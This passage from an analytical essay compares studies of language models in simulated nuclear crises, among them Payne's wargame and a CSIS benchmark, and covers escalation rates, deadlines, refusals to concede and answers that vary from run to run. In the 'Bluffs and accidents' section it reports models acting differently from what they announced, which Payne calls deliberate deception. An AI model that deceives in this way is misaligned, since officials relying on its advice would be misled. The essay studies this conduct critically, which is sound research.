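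The last column needs the most care because it includes both deliberate choices and simulated accidents. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never did, although some of the paper's footnotes say it did. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme, to simulate an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and the program changed both to all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper still cites these games as evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to wage all-out war. The objection is correct, though GPT-5.2 had already taken an enormous risk in the game where it ordered several nuclear strikes.

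#### The 95% figure

Most reports of the study quoted a figure of 95%, but they differed on what it measured. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to signalling in the headline, but Payne, quoted in the same release, applies it to tactical nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* also applies it to tactical use, which it reports in 20 of 21 games. AI Frontiers went further and wrote that models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time.

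In its main results, the paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games and that actual use was less common. It later reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Both can be true, because the second figure requires only one side to use the weapons. In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

Payne's figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high because it includes every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of the higher steps are only threats, such as aiming at the enemy's cities and demanding surrender. In three cases, a side made this kind of threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. An accident could also turn a threat into a strike.

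The 95% figure is a share of games, not of decisions. The models made about 650 decisions. Payne counted 28 that were at the level of a nuclear strike or above and came before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had also made such a decision on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or 11% of all decisions.

#### Deadlines

Twelve of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the other nine could run for 40. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use in every game and won six out of eight. On the last turn of a game it was losing, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, partly because it treated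 GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness.

Payne suggests that training from human feedback gives a model a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute ban, and that a deadline can push it over the threshold. This would matter for safety testing, since a model that looks cautious without a deadline might be dangerous with one. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the briefing told the model that its enemy was about to attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn of that scenario. It may have been responding to the deadline or following its briefing. To separate the two, Payne would have to run the same story with and without a deadline.

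#### No concessions

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the models had little reason to concede in this game. Several briefings included warnings that backing down would lose allies or invite new challenges. The side that escalated further gained territory, so conceding usually meant losing it. Threatening to destroy cities also gained much less territory before either side had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one. The models did not see the numbers behind these rules, but they saw the result of every turn.

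The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 played under the same rules and usually held back when there was no deadline, even though it kept losing as a result. The best way to learn how much the rules mattered would be to have people play the same game. If experienced officers also refused to concede, that would suggest the refusals came more from the game's design than from the models.

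#### Bluffs and accidents

Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low. At nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time. Payne describes this as deliberate deception and cites the models' written reasoning, in which they discuss exploiting their reputations. That reasoning came before the choice, but this does not prove it caused the choice. Neither side saw the other's announcement until both had moved, so a false one could not mislead the opponent on that turn and could only affect how much the opponent trusted later announcements.

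Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The program notified the model responsible that the escalation was unintended and invited it to say so, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. They also backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. By contrast, the British politicians in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, who read about automated threats and were not trying to win a game, became slightly less willing to defy them.

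### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, uses many short questions instead of long games. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The rest concern arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to acquire them. The researchers varied which country makes the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

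In one escalation scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The model advises the United States and must choose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. In the published example, Gemini recommends a nuclear threat, arguing that it would set a clear limit without starting a nuclear war.

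Across all the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, had the lowest and highest rates, respectively. Random choice would have produced a rate of 40%, since two of the five options were nuclear. Almost all the nuclear answers were threats. Claude never chose nuclear use. Gemini chose it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but also chose not to escalate more often than any other model, in 58%.

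Models that were cautious about escalation were not always cautious on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven. A military or foreign ministry that tested a model only on crises could therefore be surprised by its advice on a treaty. Every model, however, advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

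#### The same question asked five times

All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 25% for the Chinese model DeepSeek. Requiring five matching answers is a demanding test, so the 43% sounds worse than it is. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would match on all five for only about 44% of prompts. More worryingly, on 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

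A model can answer the same question differently each time, so anyone who asks only once may be misled. If a model recommends a nuclear option 20% of the time, there is a 32% chance that only one of two officers who ask it separately will get a nuclear recommendation. A staff that asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one, and someone who already favours a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommends it.

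Some of the variation came from the test's design. The researchers used a temperature setting that allows a fair amount of randomness, and they shuffled the order of the options each time. A lower temperature would probably have made the answers more consistent. But it would not have made them better justified, and an officer who kept getting the same answer might become too confident in it.

#### Which country, and how urgent

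The country being advised had a larger effect than the added pressure. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 20% when they advised Pakistan, compared with about 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine countries. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

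The researchers decline to call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. The models also seem to draw on information about each country. The researchers closely read a small sample of answers, and a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. However, according to Elbaum and Panter, an earlier study also led by Benjamin Jensen found that models acted most aggressively as the United States or Britain. That study covered foreign policy more broadly, so the ranking of countries may depend on which kinds of force a test includes.

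To test the effect of pressure, the researchers added one sentence that described the situation as a threat to the state's survival and another that raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, these sentences increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek changed significantly, by 5.4 points. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the results don't show whether the models were responding to the threat or to the mention of a nuclear strike.

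All the prompts were in English. The researchers cite another study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Payne's game and the benchmark measured different things, so the drop from 86% for Claude in the game to 0% in the benchmark does not show that the newer version had become much safer.

| | *AI Arms and Influence* | *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* |
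|---|---|---|
| What the percentage counts | Games in which a model crossed a line at least once | Single answers |
| What counts as nuclear | Nuclear use, plus two kinds of extreme threat | Any nuclear threat or use |
| Options | 30, again on every turn | 5, once |
| Countries | Two invented ones | Nine real ones |
| Opponent | Another model that responds | None |
| Reward for escalating | Territory | None |

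Even when few choices are nuclear strikes, a large share of games can include one. Suppose two sides each make 15 choices in a game, and each choice has an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use. At least one side will then use a nuclear weapon in 45% of games. If the chance is 10%, the share rises to 96%. Real choices are not independent, since one strike makes another more likely.

GPT-5.2 is the only model included in both tests. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games, while in the benchmark it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of its escalation answers. The same model produced both results, so the difference must come from the design of the tests.

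### Training, goals or rules

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie point to the models' training texts. The classics of nuclear strategy mostly concern threats and resolve, and little has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained only on the public statements may therefore overestimate leaders' willingness. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

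In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that models escalate because of how the games are designed. The researchers, who work at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The models set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, even after the researchers gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers ordered Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

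League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version, and they admit that they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model in one scenario, varying whether the model has an assigned goal and whether it chooses from a list. If nuclear use appeared mainly when the model had an assigned goal, earlier results would reflect the researchers' instructions as much as the models themselves. The danger would remain, since a model used as a military adviser would normally have an assigned goal too.

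More realistic scenarios may also lead to less extreme results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan. Nuclear use usually came when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and it usually stayed limited. Keay gives no rates, so other researchers cannot check how much the added detail changed the results.

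Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the current situation. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened in the game. The countries and leaders in Payne's simulation closely resemble those of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which might have caused a similar problem. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently given the same background, and that the real crisis ended without nuclear use. Both points are evidence against simple repetition, although the models may have drawn on Cold War strategy books rather than on the events.

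### When models only advise

Singer's objection that leaders would never defer to a machine also applies to these simulations. Payne and the CSIS researchers do not want models to make nuclear decisions, but they think models could still influence those decisions by advising leaders.

That possibility justifies testing the models, but these tests do not show that bad advice would change a decision. To show that, researchers would have to compare officers' choices in a simulated crisis with and without a model's help. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to expect an effect, though none involved a nuclear recommendation that the officers had hours to discuss. The CSIS researchers list studies of people working with models among the next steps.

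A human baseline would also help show whether recommending a nuclear threat 20% of the time is reckless or normal. Neither Payne nor the CSIS researchers gave people the same choices. The CSIS researchers left people out partly because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a large and varied group. But measuring that disagreement would be useful, because a model that gave mixed answers would seem less erratic if experts split evenly on the same scenario.

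Fixed answer options distort some results more than others. In a small check, the CSIS researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14 arms control cases, they proposed to cooperate under certain conditions, so the high rates of refusal on arms control may partly reflect the lack of a conditional option. The escalation results seem more reliable, since most of the alternatives models proposed across all subjects resembled an option already listed.

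Specific figures from these studies may no longer hold for newer models, but the methods are less affected by the models' age. Payne expected newer versions to replace the three models soon, and they have. The CSIS researchers limit their findings to the versions they tested, and have released their scenarios so that others can repeat the test. League and Dawson point out that running one model thousands of times measures that model's bias more precisely but does not show whether other models share it.

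A defence ministry would also use a model with its own instructions, secret documents and software, any of which could change the answers. Elbaum and Panter changed their results greatly with fewer than 50 words. The most relevant test would therefore use the exact system that officers will have, and be repeated after every update. Such a test could reveal dangerous advice, but it could not prove that the model would never give any in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model will not make a decision that leads to catastrophic escalation.
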